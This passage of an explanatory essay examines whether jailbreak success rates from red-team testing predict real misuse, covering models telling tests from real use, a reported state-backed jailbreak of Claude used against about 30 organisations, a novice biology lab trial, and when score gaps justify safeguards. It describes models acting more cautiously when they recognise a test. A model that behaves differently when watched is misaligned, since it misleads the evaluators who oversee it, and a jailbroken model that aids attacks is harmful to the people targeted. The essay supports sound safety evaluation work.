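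Models can often tell tests from real use, which may also help explain the gap between the two. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from standard tests as tests, along with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests covered coding, mathematics and misaligned behaviour, not jailbreaks. But if a model also recognises a red team's prompts as a test and becomes more cautious, the red team's success rate will be lower than it would be in real use.

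Sampling real traffic is a poor way to study the rarest and worst failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Red teams are supposed to find such cases, so the two methods measure different things.

### Misuse reports and a laboratory trial

Developers also report misuse they detect. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had jailbroken Claude and used it in attacks on about 30 organisations, a small number of which succeeded. Such reports show that jailbreaks matter outside the laboratory, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them because they leave out failed attempts and undetected successes. A developer with good monitoring may also look worse than a careless one because it detects and reports more misuse.

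Trials with people can test whether a model's help is useful in practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a preregistered trial, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without language models. They tested whether models' strong results on biology benchmarks translate into practical skill, which also depends on hands-on technique and on whether a beginner can get good advice from a model and apply it. Of the participants with language models, 5.2% completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

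So few people finished in either group that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 9 points lower with a model to 6 points higher, and a 6-point increase would nearly double the rate. The people with models also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

The trial provides evidence about the later steps in the chain, usefulness and execution, for novices using models from mid-2025. It didn't measure how easily anyone can break a model's safeguards. If a model's advice doesn't help a beginner in the laboratory, even a 100% jailbreak success rate adds little to what that beginner can do. The same success rate becomes more worrying as models improve. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a 12% success rate would be much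 more serious for a model like this than for one from 2025.

The most direct test of criterion validity would compare the red-team scores of many models with how much people later misused each one. Such studies are hard to find and would be hard to do, partly because serious incidents are rare. Suppose one model leads to one incident a year and another leads to two. To distinguish them reliably, a researcher would need about 70 incidents in total, or more than 20 years of data, but developers replace their models within months. Victims may also never learn that an AI model was involved. Popular models attract more attackers, so a fair comparison would also require the number of attempts on each model, which attackers don't report.

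Developers' reactions would complicate the results further. They fix many of the faults that red teams find, and they tend to put the strongest safeguards on the models that worry them most. A model with a high attack success rate in testing might therefore be misused less than one with a lower rate. The correlation between attack success rates and misuse across models could be zero or negative even if every score was accurate at the time of testing.

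### When a score is enough to act on

Many decisions don't require a forecast of how many incidents will occur. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible and sets a minimum for what attackers can achieve. If a known method breaks a system 40% of the time, an attacker using the same method should do about as well until the developer changes the system, and a more skilled attacker may do better. A low success rate doesn't show that better attackers would also do poorly. High success rates are therefore more informative than low ones, if the grader is accurate.

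Success rates can also guide a choice between two versions of one system, because most of the unknown factors are the same for both. If versions 1 and 2 have the same users, filters and kinds of request, then

$$\frac{\text{expected harm}_1}{\text{expected harm}_2}=\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

and the developer can compare them without knowing how often people attack or how bad the results would be. The factors won't cancel exactly. The attacks that survive a new safeguard may be the ones that other filters miss, as in Luo's experiment, and attackers may try harder when their usual methods stop working.

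Such errors matter less when the difference in success rates is large. The guard model that reduced the success rate from 74% to 3% cut it by a factor of about 25. It would fail to reduce harm only if attackers made about 25 times as many attempts, if the remaining successes were about 25 times as harmful on average, or if some smaller combination of the two had the same effect. A developer could reasonably install it on that evidence, as long as it didn't block too many harmless requests. The same errors matter much more for a fall from 12% to 9%, because the benefit would disappear if the remaining successes were a third more harmful on average.
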